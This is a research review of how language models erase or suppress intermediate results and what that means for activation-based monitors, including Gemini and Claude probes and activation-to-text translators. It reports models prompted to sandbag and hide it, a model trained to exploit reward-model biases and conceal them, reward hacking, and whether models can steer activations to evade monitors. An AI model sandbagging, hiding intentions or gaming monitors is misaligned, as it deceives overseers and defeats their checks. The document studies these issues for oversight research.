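Some models are built to do more of their reasoning without writing it out. A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times, and theoretical work shows that $m$ loops can simulate $m$ steps of written reasoning. *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?* (Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues, 2026), which cites this result, examines two small released models that follow chains of facts stored in their weights. The prompt gives the starting entity and the relations, and the models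 are trained to predict only the final entity. Both models repeat a block of four layers with a 768-dimensional stream.

Linear probes found the intermediate entities in the expected order in both models. In the model always trained with six loops, earlier entities stayed readable after later ones appeared. In the model trained with a varying number of loops, between two and eight, earlier entities became less readable as the computation went on, which is the clearest case in these studies of intermediate reasoning steps fading.

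The cause of the difference is unclear. The second model also trained on longer chains, up to 22 steps instead of 13, and for about five times as many epochs. Longer chains give a model more results to fit into the same stream. A model that may have to answer after only two loops might also learn to keep its latest result prominent. Massoli and colleagues trained further models to compare how soon the two methods reach an answer, but not to find out why the traces fade.

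The probes also don't show how the trace fades. They are linear, and Massoli and colleagues warn that a probe's failure to read information doesn't establish that the information is absent. The model could be subtracting old entities, writing over them or moving them into another format. Old results became less prominent even in the model that kept them readable. Across 1,069 chains, the researchers measured the share of variation between states associated with the fourth entity's identity, beyond what shuffled labels would give. That share rose from 0.05 to 0.63 and then fell to 0.42, while the fifth entity's share grew from 0.003 to 0.40. This pattern doesn't require deletion, because adding new content without removing the old would also produce it.

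The researchers also tested which information the six-loop model uses. On ten-step chains, they took the most advanced entity the model had reached and replaced its representation, at a single token, with one from another chain. When they did this at loops 2 to 5, the final answer followed the other chain 79% to 97% of the time, compared with 10% to 21% for random directions. When the replacement came from a chain that had reached the same entity by a different route, the answer stayed the same more than 99.5% of the time. Replacing that token's whole state had almost as little effect. The rest of the computation therefore hardly depends on any record of the route at that token, even though earlier entities remain readable in the network.

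In a looped model, the trace left in the cache depends on which keys and values the system stores. Each loop computes its own, so if the system stores them all, a later loop can't remove what an earlier one left. If it stores only those from the last loop, the earlier ones disappear, whatever the model does. Another kind of hidden reasoning feeds the model's final vector, instead of a word, back in as the next input. Each of these vectors has its own token position, so in an ordinary transformer its keys and values stay in the cache like those of any other token.

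### What an ordinary transformer cannot reach

A layer cannot change keys and values that the model has already computed from the stream. In LLaMA 2 7B, the intermediate answer became readable around layer 9 at the end of the first step. A component that removed it at layer 16 would therefore leave about seven layers of cached keys and values unchanged.

In models like Zhang and colleagues', the second token has to read the intermediate answer from the first token's keys and values, so answering the question requires a trace in the cache. Removing the answer from the first token's stream before the model computes those entries would break the reasoning, and removing it afterwards would leave the trace in the cache.

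In a model that does all its steps at the last token, like Yao and colleagues', the MLPs can use a result without any other token reading it. The cache may not record every direction of the stream, so such a model could in principle keep a result in directions that only its MLPs read, then subtract it later without the cache ever recording it. Training would have to keep the result out of the cache in every layer between the writing and the subtraction, and the multi-step studies did not test for this.

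The model can also recompute an erased intermediate answer when it is needed later. The words "spins webs" stay in the context, so a later token can attend to them and arrive at "spider" again.

### A memory that overwrites

Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a matrix $S$ of fixed size. In the simplest version, each token adds the product $v k^\top$ of its value and key to the matrix, and a later token reads it by multiplying $S$ by a query. The matrix can hold only as many separate keys as it has dimensions, after which they start to interfere. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, therefore combine two ways of making room:

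$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$$

Here $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ are numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from its input. Multiplying out the bracket gives three terms:

| Term | What it does |
|---|---|
| $\alpha_t S_{t-1}$ | Weakens everything in the matrix by the same factor |
| $-\alpha_t\beta_t (S_{t-1}k_t)k_t^\top$ | Reads the old value stored under the current key and subtracts it |
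| $+\beta_t v_t k_t^\top$ | Writes the new value under that key |

The first term is decay. The second and third together replace one value with another, and the second alone erases. An ordinary transformer has to learn to erase, whereas this architecture has the operation built in.

If the key has length 1 and $\beta_t = 1$, then reading the new matrix with the same key gives

$$S_t k_t = \alpha_t (S_{t-1}k_t - S_{t-1}k_t) + v_t = v_t$$

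so nothing of the old value is left under that key, whatever $\alpha_t$ is. Take a matrix with a single row, (21, 5), which stores 21 under the key (1, 0) and 5 under the key (0, 1). The model now writes 42 under (1, 0) with $\alpha = 0.9$. The new row is (42, 4.5): the 21 has been replaced and the 5 has decayed. If the first number had been 1,000, the row would still be (42, 4.5). This is strict deletion from the matrix.

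In the published design, however, $\beta_t$ stays below 1, so a small part of the old value survives. With $\beta = 0.9$, the first number would be 0.9 × 0.1 × 21 + 0.9 × 42 = 39.69, of which 1.89 comes from the old 21.

Old information can also survive if it was stored under a different key. Suppose the model had stored 21 in an empty matrix under the key (0.8, 0.6), giving the row (16.8, 12.6). It then writes 42 under (1, 0), with $\beta = 1$ and no decay. The row becomes (42, 12.6), and anyone who knows the old key can divide 12.6 by 0.6 to recover 21. *Erase-then-Delta Attention* (2026) identifies the same weakness in this family of designs. The model erases only at the address where it is writing, so it cannot selectively remove outdated content stored under another key. The paper proposes giving the erase step its own address.

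Tests with 1.3-billion-parameter models show that such memories do lose access to earlier content. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh hid an item in a long text and asked for it at the end:

| Update rule | Pass-key, 8,000 tokens | Long random identifier, 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Decay only (Mamba2) | 30.4% | 4.6% |
| Replacement only (DeltaNet) | 98.8% | 22.4% |
| Both (Gated DeltaNet) | 91.8% | 27.6% |

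On the pass-key task, the model with only decay did far worse than the others, although it had scored 99.2% at 1,000 tokens. But the scores only count correct answers, so the model may sometimes have failed to retrieve an item that was still partly in the matrix.

Large models often mix the two kinds of memory. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes a design by the Chinese developer Kimi that has one layer of global attention for every three layers with a matrix memory. The global layers keep the keys and values of earlier tokens available, so a result that the model has overwritten in the matrix layers may still be readable there. The design also sets a lower limit on $\alpha$, which prevents the model from clearing the whole matrix in one step.

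### Changing how layers pass information on

The same update can run from layer to layer instead of from token to token. *Deep Delta Learning* (2026) applies it to the residual stream, which becomes a matrix $X$:

$$X_{l+1} = X_l + \beta_l k_l (v_l^\top - k_l^\top X_l)$$

With a unit key and $\beta_l = 1$, the content along $k_l$ after the update is exactly $v_l^\top$. A layer in an ordinary transformer has to estimate the current value to remove it, but this update reads the value directly, so a layer can remove an intermediate result from the stream much more cleanly. The update still can't change keys and values that attention stored earlier.

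Hyper-connections also widen the stream into several parallel copies, which each layer mixes. *Depth Memory* (González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that restricts the mixing matrix so that each row and each column sums to approximately 1. Mixing then roughly preserves the sum of the copies. It can reduce the differences between them, but a layer still has to subtract something they all share to remove it.

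Attention residuals go in the opposite direction, and keep more. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, replace the running sum with a weighted one. The input to layer $l$ is

$$a_l = \sum_{i<l} w_{l,i}\, v_i$$

where $v_0$ is the token's embedding, each later $v_i$ is the separate output of an earlier layer, and the weights are positive and sum to 1. In an ordinary transformer, as Luo, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Multi-Head Attention Residuals*, point out, earlier features are still part of the sum but later layers can't address them individually. With attention residuals, layer 30 can go back to the output of layer 3.

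Attention residuals weaken erasure because each layer assigns its own weights to the outputs of earlier layers. Suppose one layer writes $v$ and another writes $-v$. In a plain sum, they cancel for every later layer. With attention residuals, they cancel for a layer that gives both a weight of 0.3, but a layer that gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.1 receives $0.5v$. A layer can also ignore an earlier output by giving it almost no weight, but this only suppresses the output, because the next layer can still read it.

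Storing every layer's output takes a lot of memory, so large models usually store sums over blocks of layers. In *Attention Residuals*, Raschka says the large experiments use about eight blocks. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on an 80-billion-parameter model, describes blocks of eight layers, counting attention and MLP layers separately. Within a block, outputs add up as usual. If a layer writes 21 and a later layer in the same block subtracts it, the block's stored sum doesn't contain 21, but if the subtraction happens in a later block, the earlier block's sum still contains it.

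Chen and colleagues also built attention residuals into a 48-billion-parameter model based on Kimi's mixed design. That model can overwrite much of what it carries from token to token, but keeps a more detailed record of what its layers computed for the current token.

### How far each design can remove a trace

The table assumes that the model has already used the intermediate result and has learned to remove it where the design allows.

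| Design | From the current token's stream | From what later tokens can read |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Yes, usually with a remainder | No: earlier keys and values stay in the cache |
| Looped transformer | Yes, in a later loop | Only if the system discards the earlier loops' keys and values |
| Gated delta rule in every layer | As in an ordinary transformer | Almost completely if the keys match, otherwise in part |
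| Gated delta rule mixed with global attention | As in an ordinary transformer | Only in the layers that use the delta rule |
| Deep Delta Learning with ordinary attention | Yes, almost exactly | No |
| Attention residuals, every output stored | No, although layers can ignore it | Depends on the type of attention |
| Attention residuals, block sums stored | Only within the same block | Depends on the type of attention |

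None of these mechanisms changes the weights, and only the delta rule lets a model rewrite the memory its later tokens depend on. The rule's developers built it to save space and improve retrieval, and tested it for those purposes. Researchers don't yet know whether trained models use it to erase their own reasoning steps, but they could find out by probing the memory matrix before and after each write.

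## What happens when a model is told not to think of something

Researchers in the multi-step studies did not tell the models to remove anything. Others have told a model to keep a concept out of mind, as psychologists told people to do with white bears and word pairs, and then looked for the concept in the model's activations. A low reading may mean that the model erased the concept, or that the concept never reached the tokens where the researchers looked.

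### Copying a sentence while avoiding a word

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested nine of Anthropic's Claude models in four steps:

1. Lindsey finds a direction for a word such as "aquariums" by recording the residual stream just before the model answers a request to talk about aquariums, then subtracting the average for other words.
2. A prompt asks the model to copy an unrelated sentence and write nothing else. It also tells the model either to think about aquariums while writing or not to think about them.
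3. While the model copies the sentence, Lindsey records its stream at each token, at layers throughout the network.
4. The score for each recording is the cosine similarity between the stream and the aquarium direction. Scores for unrelated words serve as a baseline.

The model writes the same sentence in both cases, so any difference in scores must come from the instruction.

In every model, the instruction to "think" raised the score above baseline and above the score for "don't think". In most models, the score for "don't think" was still somewhat above baseline. The gap between the two scores opened in the second half of the layers and narrowed again near the end. Its size varied a great deal between words and sentences.

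Incentives worked about as well as orders on Opus 4.1, whether the prompt promised a reward for thinking about the word or threatened a punishment. Remarks that merely contained the word, such as "I often think about aquariums" or "I don't often think about aquariums", produced a much smaller gap or none, so a negation near the word is not enough to explain the effect.

The models differed most in the last layer. There, the score after "think" had fallen back to baseline in Opus 4 and 4.1 but was still raised in the older Claude 3 models. Lindsey describes the older models' signal as a "motor impulse", as if the word were on its way to the output, and the newer models' signal as "silent".

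A replication found the same basic pattern in 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. The gap showed no clear trend with model size. The return to baseline was clearest in the two largest Qwen models and absent in all the Tulu models. It also depended on the word, occurring in Qwen3-14B for "mirrors" but not for "denim". "Motor impulse" may be a misleading name, because models whose signal stayed high in the last layer still copied the sentence without adding the word.

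Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude similar instructions and examined the effect with the Jacobian lens. The instructions changed what the lens showed, but a weak trace of a forbidden word remained. In the replication, prompts adapted from theirs, including "Whatever you do, do not think about" the word, gave no more control over the concept directions than Lindsey's prompts did.

### How low the signal goes

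Lindsey's unrelated words don't show how strongly a model would represent aquariums if nobody had mentioned them. Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, therefore added runs with no instruction about the concept. They tested 25 open models of 4 to 744 billion parameters on ten concepts and 50 sentences. For each concept, they projected the stream onto the concept's direction and computed an effect size:

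$$d' = \frac{\text{mean with instruction} - \text{mean without}}{\text{standard deviation without}}$$

If the projection has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 without an instruction, and a mean of 30 after "think", then $d'$ is 10. The table shows five of the models. The "do not think" column reverses the sign, so a positive number means the concept fell below its no-instruction level.

| Model | Think | Do not think | Think only at one layer |
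|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.6V 106B | 16.06 | 0.15 | 0.050 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.96 | 0.43 | 0.027 |
| Qwen 3-Coder 480B | 10.93 | −0.35 | 0.005 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.38 | 1.45 | −0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.74 | 0.28 | −0.007 |

Most models can reduce a concept to roughly the level it has when nobody mentions it, but not much further. The small positive values for a drop below that level are weak evidence of one, because the measure takes its value from the layer with the largest effect, and that value would be positive by chance alone. Only Gemma 4 31B stands out. By contrast, people in the think/no-think task recalled words they had suppressed less well than words they had left alone.

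The last column comes from an instruction to think about the concept only at a given layer, which no model managed to do. Whatever a layer writes stays in the stream until something removes it, so to confine "bread" to layer 20, a model would have to write it there and subtract it soon afterwards. The failure suggests that models can't erase a concept on request at a chosen depth, though they may also be unable to tell which layer is which.

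The models were better at controlling a concept's strength and timing. When the prompt asked for level 1, 2, 3 or 4, nearly all of them produced intensities in the correct order. They could also raise the concept toward the end of the sentence on request, but they could not switch it on or off at an exact word. Gemma 3 27B could raise a concept while factoring polynomials without losing accuracy.

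The choice between cosine and projection also affects how successful suppression looks. A projection is the cosine multiplied by the length of the stream. In the later layers of Gemma 3 27B, the cosine stayed above its no-instruction level after "do not think", much as in Lindsey's experiment, but the stream became shorter, which brought the projection close to its no-instruction level. For example, a stream of length 100 with a cosine of 0.10 and a stream of length 80 with a cosine of 0.125 both have a projection of 10. Components rescale the stream before they read it, so shortening the stream does not weaken the concept in what they read. Some of the apparent suppression in this model may therefore result only from measuring it by projection.

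### Forbidden concepts and the tokens that name them

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, found that a forbidden concept stays readable. Their prompts told models not to mention a concept, which is a weaker demand than not thinking of it, because a model can comply without changing its activations. They gave Llama 3.1 8B 136 writing tasks, such as describing an arctic environment, in five versions. The first added nothing, the second asked the model to include a white bear, and the third told it not to mention a white bear. The fourth told it not to mention "a large white mammal living in arctic regions", without naming the animal, and the fifth told it not to mention something unrelated, such as flowers.

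Linear probes for each concept gave the highest scores when the prompt asked for the concept, lower scores when it forbade it, and much lower scores when the concept was absent. Overall, the results did not show a strong white-bear effect, in which the forbidden concept would score higher than the requested one. Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B showed the same order of scores with the indirect wording.

How long the concept stays readable depends on which tokens the probe uses. The probe takes one vector per text, so Ramnauth and Scassellati tried three ways to combine, or "pool", the vectors from many positions. The table gives the largest difference in probe score between forbidden and absent concepts, on a scale from 0 to 1.

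| Tokens used | Largest difference | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | 0.278 | 3 |
| Average of all tokens | 0.632 | 1 |
| Only tokens that refer to the concept | 0.810 | 4 |

With the last token, the difference peaked in the first few layers and then faded, but with the average it stayed high through nearly the whole network.

The average includes the words of the instruction, and the tokens "white bear" will represent a white bear whatever the model does afterwards. Suppose a text has ten tokens, and the concept has a strength of 1 at the token that names it and 0 at the others. Its strength is then 0 at the last token and 0.1 on average, while a text without the concept gives 0 for both. The high average therefore mostly reflects the concept's presence in the prompt. The last token is better for detecting suppression. However, in "Do not mention white bear" it comes right after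 the name, so the early peak may partly reflect attention to neighboring words.

The indirect version also raised the probe score, by as much as 0.529 in the last layer. Ramnauth and Scassellati argue from this that wording can't be the whole explanation, but a description can put the concept into the prompt's activations just as a name can, because models compute "spider" from "the animal that spins webs". The replies are better evidence that the concept affects what the model writes. They contained no forbidden words, but were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than replies to prompts that never raised it, by 0.012 on a similarity scale.

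### Whether a forbidden word rebounds

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, looked for the second half of the human effect, in which distraction brings the thought back. They gave nine models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B, a topic, an instruction not to mention a certain word, and up to 1,024 tokens of distracting text. They then measured how likely each model was to produce the word next. This measure did not use the models' activations.

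Mann and colleagues report a rebound immediately after the instruction in most models. It was strongest with distracting text on the same topic and weakest with repetition. GPT-OSS-20B showed little or none. Their main measure of rebound at distractor length $\ell$ is

$$\Delta s(\ell) = \log_2 p(\text{word} \mid \ell) - \mu$$

where $\mu$ is the average of $\log_2 p(\text{word})$ over the longest 5% of distractors. They treat this as the word's natural level, on the assumption that the instruction has worn off by then. A second measure uses a matched prompt without the instruction.

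Both baselines make a rebound easy to find. A word that has just appeared in a text usually becomes more likely to appear again, whether or not anyone has forbidden it. Consider some invented probabilities:

| Prompt | Probability of the word | $\log_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids the word just before the measurement | 1/64 | −6 |
| Forbids it, then continues with a very long text | 1/256 | −8 |
| Never mentions it | 1/1,024 | −10 |
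| Mentions it just before, without forbidding it | 1/16 | −4 |

The forbidden word has rebounded by 2 bits compared with the long text, and by 4 bits compared with the prompt that never mentions it. But it is 2 bits less likely than after the prompt that mentions the word without forbidding it, so the instruction worked. Neither of the baselines Mann and colleagues used mentions the word without forbidding it. Their main measure also averages zero at the longest distractors by definition, so it can't detect a word that returns after a long delay, as happens when people are told not to think of a white bear.

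They also switched attention heads off one at a time and found that 15 to 20 heads, mostly in the middle layers, typically accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. These heads could just be copying a recent word, and self-repair makes such estimates uncertain.

### Changing activations without knowing the target

All the prompts so far name or describe the concept. In neurofeedback experiments, people see a score computed from their brain activity and learn by trial and error to change it, without knowing what it measures. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapted this for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. The researchers showed a model up to 256 sentences, each labeled 0 or 1 according to the model's own activations along some direction, such as one that separates moral from immoral behavior, and then told it to imitate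 one of the labels.

The model's activations moved in the requested direction when it wrote its own sentence. They still did, but much less, when the researchers supplied an unrelated sentence as the model's reply. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can control their activations to some extent and might use this to evade oversight.

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) object in *In-Context Neurofeedback* that the model could succeed without any access to its activations. If the sentences with label 1 are all about kindness, a model can infer the pattern and plan another sentence about kindness. The plan may then show up in its activations even when someone else supplies the words. Similarly, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that classifiers that saw only the input predicted such labels as well as the models that reported them.

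Aoki and colleagues require a model to have privileged access, meaning that it can use information in its internal states that an outsider could not work out from the text. Their models repeated one fixed sentence for 50 turns and received only a score after each turn. The score rewarded one side of a probe, such as positive sentiment, rewarded the other side, or was random. In 45 of 120 comparisons, the probe's output or the model's own description of the sentence differed significantly in the rewarded direction. But the effects were small and inconsistent across models and datasets. On the sentiment data, the probe's output also rose when the scores were random.

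*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok et al., 2026) separated the two explanations by having one model write sentences that were scored using another model's activations. When Gemma-4-31B could choose its sentences freely, it moved its own scores by 24 points on a 100-point scale. It moved other models' scores by similar amounts, so much of its success must have come from learning which sentences score well.

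Baldelli and colleagues then held the sentence constant and compared runs in which the model had to raise the score with runs in which it had to lower it. Seven of the ten models showed no control over the score. In the other three, the final scores differed slightly in the requested direction, by 0.4 points for Gemma-4-31B, 1.1 for Qwen3.6-27B and 1.8 for Qwen3.5-27B. They can't fully rule out that the random scores in their control runs had different effects under the two instructions. When the score came from a monitor for deception or one of five other concepts, no model learned to lower it, although Qwen3.5-27B could raise it by about a point.

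Some control therefore exists without free choice of words, as Ji-An and colleagues argued, but it explains little of the original effect, as Aoki and colleagues argued. If a model knows what a probe targets, it matters little to an overseer whether the model changes its activations through privileged access or through an ordinary plan to write something kind. Privileged access would matter if the model didn't know the target, but the effects found so far in that case are tiny.

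### Three explanations for a low signal

A probe or concept direction may give a low reading because the model never amplified the concept at that position, because it amplified the concept and then removed it after use, or because the concept is still in use in a form that the instrument doesn't detect. Each explanation makes predictions that a single low reading can't test.

| Explanation | What a further test should find |
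|---|---|
| Never amplified | The signal is low at every layer, and new probes find no more than in a run without the concept |
| Removed after use | The signal rises and then falls, and blocking the component that removes it keeps the signal high |
| Hidden while in use | Behavior that needs the concept continues, and a new probe or a swap of activations reveals it |

The results for "don't think" instructions fit the first explanation best. Lindsey's experiment and the replication showed no large rise in the concept at any depth on the copied sentence, and Kowalski and colleagues found levels close to those without an instruction. But all of them measured the concept along one fixed direction, so they could have missed it in another format. The copying task also can't separate the first explanation from the third, because copying a sentence about a bus doesn't require thinking of bread,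 and the output wouldn't show whether the concept was in use.

The return to baseline after "think" in Opus 4.1 looks more like removal. The signal was clearly there in the middle layers, so the first explanation fails. But a cosine also falls when other components add unrelated content to the stream, and the last layers add a lot of content about the next token. Lindsey suggests that newer models may lose the signal because they are more confident about that token. In the replication, confidence usually formed before the signal declined, but it did not consistently form later for words whose signal declined later.

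Ji-An and colleagues found a similar drop. The effect of their instructions on the moral direction grew through the layers, then fell sharply at the last one. They interpreted this as components "actively erasing" the signal. Unlike Janiak and colleagues, who studied GELU-4L, they did not identify the components responsible, although the same test would work here. Even if that test confirmed removal, "after use" would be an overstatement for the copying task, which doesn't require the model to use the word.

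Ramnauth and Scassellati's last-token result also shows a rise and a fall. They used a separate probe for each layer, so a simple change of format is a less likely explanation than it would be with one fixed direction. The fall could reflect either removal or overwriting, since later layers also write other information at that position.

Testing the third explanation requires a task in which the model needs the concept. The replication used sandbagging, which means deliberately performing badly. It prompted two Qwen3 models to answer questions about hazardous subjects incorrectly, answer ordinary questions normally, and hide this from the user. It then applied a linear probe for deception to the visible answers. In some runs, the prompt also included an instruction to suppress signs of deception, a statement that deception was irrelevant, or a mention of the probe.

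| Qwen3-32B | Correct answers on hazardous subjects |
|---|---|
| No instruction to sandbag | 74% |
| Sandbagging | 22% |
| Sandbagging, with one of the three additions | 19–21% |

The models went on deceiving, and none of the additions lowered the probe's score. Both models had shown clear control in the copying task, but that control did not carry over to hiding deception while deceiving. The test covered only two models and one kind of probe.

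Kowalski and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for simple concepts. They found that a model told to suppress one can hide it, though imperfectly, from several kinds of activation monitor. The two results need not conflict. Bread is a concrete concept that the copying task does not require, so a monitor that finds almost no trace of it may be correct. Deception is probably more spread out in the activations, and a sandbagging model has to keep track of which answers to get wrong.

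### Deliberate control or ordinary attention

Lindsey proposes that the instruction could mark a word as more or less worth attending to, and attention heads would then copy more or less of it into the tokens of the reply. A model does something similar whenever a prompt tells it which part of a document to use. Words like "control" and "think" suggest a more complex mechanism, in which the model inspects its activations and adjusts them.

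On this account, "don't think about aquariums" leaves the word in the residual stream and the key-value cache at the instruction's tokens, but the attention heads carry little of it to later tokens. The concept would then be suppressed rather than erased. This would also reconcile two results that seem to disagree. Ramnauth and Scassellati find the forbidden concept when their average includes the instruction, while Kowalski and colleagues find almost none of it when they look only at the reply.

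Several other findings are consistent with simple marking. The effect appears in a model with only 270 million parameters and does not grow with model size, which would be surprising if it required sophisticated self-monitoring. Models can't target a particular layer, and attention gives them no obvious way to do so. Kowalski and colleagues found the strongest signal on punctuation and on words like "the", which carry little content and so leave more room in the residual stream. Models can also set four levels of intensity, which simple marking explains less clearly, though a mark could vary in strength.

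Ramnauth and Scassellati found attention heads in the middle layers that attended more to the concept's tokens when the prompt forbade the concept than when it asked for it, which the simplest version does not predict. These heads might help detect when the model is about to use the word, as one of the two processes in Wegner's theory does in people. Nobody has yet switched these heads off to see whether the model then uses the word, or blocked attention to the instruction to see whether the signal after "think" disappears.

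Attention to a marked word best explains most of the results, but it can't explain the small effects that Baldelli and colleagues measured with a fixed sentence. The two Qwen models moved their scores just as much when the prompt did not explain what the score measured and so gave them no word to attend to.

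## What erasure means for activation monitors

A prompt can make a model hide some concepts but not others. The subtraction that models learn in training needs no such prompt, so it could affect a monitor on any input. The size of the effect depends on which layers and tokens the monitor reads and how it combines the scores.

### Probes at Google and Anthropic

The best-documented monitors are designed to detect misuse by users. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read one middle layer of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash at every token of the prompt. Google drew on this work for the probes it now runs in Gemini.

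Each token gets its own score, so the monitor has to combine up to a million scores into one decision. The simplest method averages them all. Another keeps a running average, in which each new score counts for half, and takes its highest value. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest one. The table compares these probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads the prompt as text and judges it.

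| | Average of all tokens | Highest running average | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 13.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| False alarms, harmless security questions | 11.4% | 16.8% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Misses, short attacks | 13.7% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses, attacks inside long prompts | 99.1% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
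| Misses, attacks worked into a story | 47.6% | 14.2% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

In a prompt of several hundred thousand tokens, a short harmful request hardly changes the average, so the first method misses almost every such attack. Training a probe directly on long prompts also solves this, but made training 22 times as expensive. The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending Flash the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain gave a lower weighted error than using either alone, though the error bars are wide.

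*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a linear probe, built at Anthropic, that detects conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe reads every layer at every token while the model writes its reply. During training, the researchers averaged its score over 16 consecutive tokens so that one odd token would not mark a whole conversation as harmful. In use, the system keeps a running average instead, because that requires storing only one number.

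When the probe's score crosses a threshold, a second model reads the conversation as text, and the system combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second model, and the whole system marked 0.05% of queries for refusal, or roughly one in 110 escalations. People spent about 1,700 hours trying to get around the system and found one serious weakness.

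Cunningham and colleagues also tested probes on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which people tried to get around the safeguards. The probe that read all layers missed about 1.4% of attacks when its threshold was set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Probes that read fewer layers did worse.

These error rates don't apply to monitors for a model's own deception, because experts can label a cyberattack request by reading the prompt, while a model's intention may exist only in its activations. Some probes, however, target the model's own conduct. Kramár and colleagues cite 2025 work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on detecting strategic deception with linear probes. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal during reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating, and describes probes that detect it.

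### Monitors that translate activations into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that, unlike a probe, needs no labeled concepts. One copy of the model writes a short text about a single activation vector, and a second copy produces a reconstruction of the vector from that text alone. The researchers train both copies to minimize the squared error of the reconstruction, so the text has to carry information about the activation. For the Claude models they tested, the reconstructions captured 60–80% of the variance.

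The texts often contain false details. One text about Korean historical records named a source that was not in the original passage. Broad themes were more reliable than specific claims, and claims that recurred across neighboring tokens were more likely to be true.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the tool to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. They translated the activations at 50 random tokens of each response into text and flagged the response if any of the 50 texts showed this suspicion. They flagged more than 5% of responses on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced a suspicion. They also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations.

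An activation oracle is a related tool, a model trained to answer a researcher's questions about an activation. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests, rewording a question changed the oracles' scores by up to ten percentage points, and the oracles produced confident but fabricated answers. An oracle may also guess a plausible answer from the question without using the activation, for example when a researcher asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian.

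*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) argues for tools that translate activations into text on the grounds that models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, solves problems without written reasoning much better than earlier Claude models. Anthropic already runs monitors based on these tools in production, but the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) likewise warns that researchers poorly understand how well many monitoring techniques work.

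### How ordinary erasure could mislead a monitor

A probe can still work after erasure because developers train it on the layer it will read. If a component in layer 19 normally removes nine tenths of a signal, a probe at layer 20 learns to use the remaining tenth, and its measured error rate already reflects the removal. The probe can fail when the model removes more of the signal in real use than in the training examples.

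Long prompts could be such a case, since neighboring layers oppose each other more as the context grows. But Kramár and colleagues' results suggest that pooling is a simpler explanation for the misses on long prompts. The first two columns of the table use the same kind of linear probe at the same layer, with different pooling. Changing the pooling reduced misses from 99% to 2%. If the model had erased the signal before the middle layer, no way of combining the scores could have recovered it.

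A version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to misbehave is a better candidate for a case where a monitor reads activations after information has been removed. Its training data included invented research about the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The model then learned to exploit those biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one translator on activations from just before the middle of the network and others on activations from about two thirds of the way through. The first produced texts about reward-model bias, while the others mentioned particular biases but not the idea that connects them.

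A monitor at the later layer would have found the symptoms but not the reason for them. The network may have subtracted the reason, but it may instead have overwritten it or changed its format, or the translator may have left it out. A better tool can find results that an older one missed. For example, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the Jacobian lens by fitting separate translations to different clusters of activations and discarding the noisy ones, and the new version found intermediate results more reliably.

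Text translators are probably more sensitive to partial erasure than probes are. If subtraction leaves a signal at a tenth of its original size, a probe can compensate with a larger weight. But a translator is trained to minimize squared error, and the smaller signal contributes only a hundredth as much to that error, so training does little to make the translator mention it.

Erasure could also cause false alarms if, as Patrawala and colleagues suspect, layers represent possible meanings and then erase the wrong ones. Given the harmless programming question "How do I kill a child process?", a layer might briefly represent violence against a child, and a monitor that reads only that layer could raise an alarm.

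Nobody has tested whether this happens in deployed monitors. The selected Gemini probe wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions, but Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14.1% of them from the text alone, so these questions are hard to judge anyway. Researchers could test the idea by checking whether the signal disappears within the next layer or two more often for the probe's false alarms than for real attacks.

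Averaging over tokens makes such false alarms less likely, because a wrong guess about one word may last only one token. But it also hides real signals that are equally brief. Suppose a score above zero raises an alarm, and one token scores 8 after 15 tokens that each score −1. The average over all 16 tokens is −0.44, so there is no alarm. A running average that gives the new token half the weight rises from −1 to 3.5, which raises an alarm.

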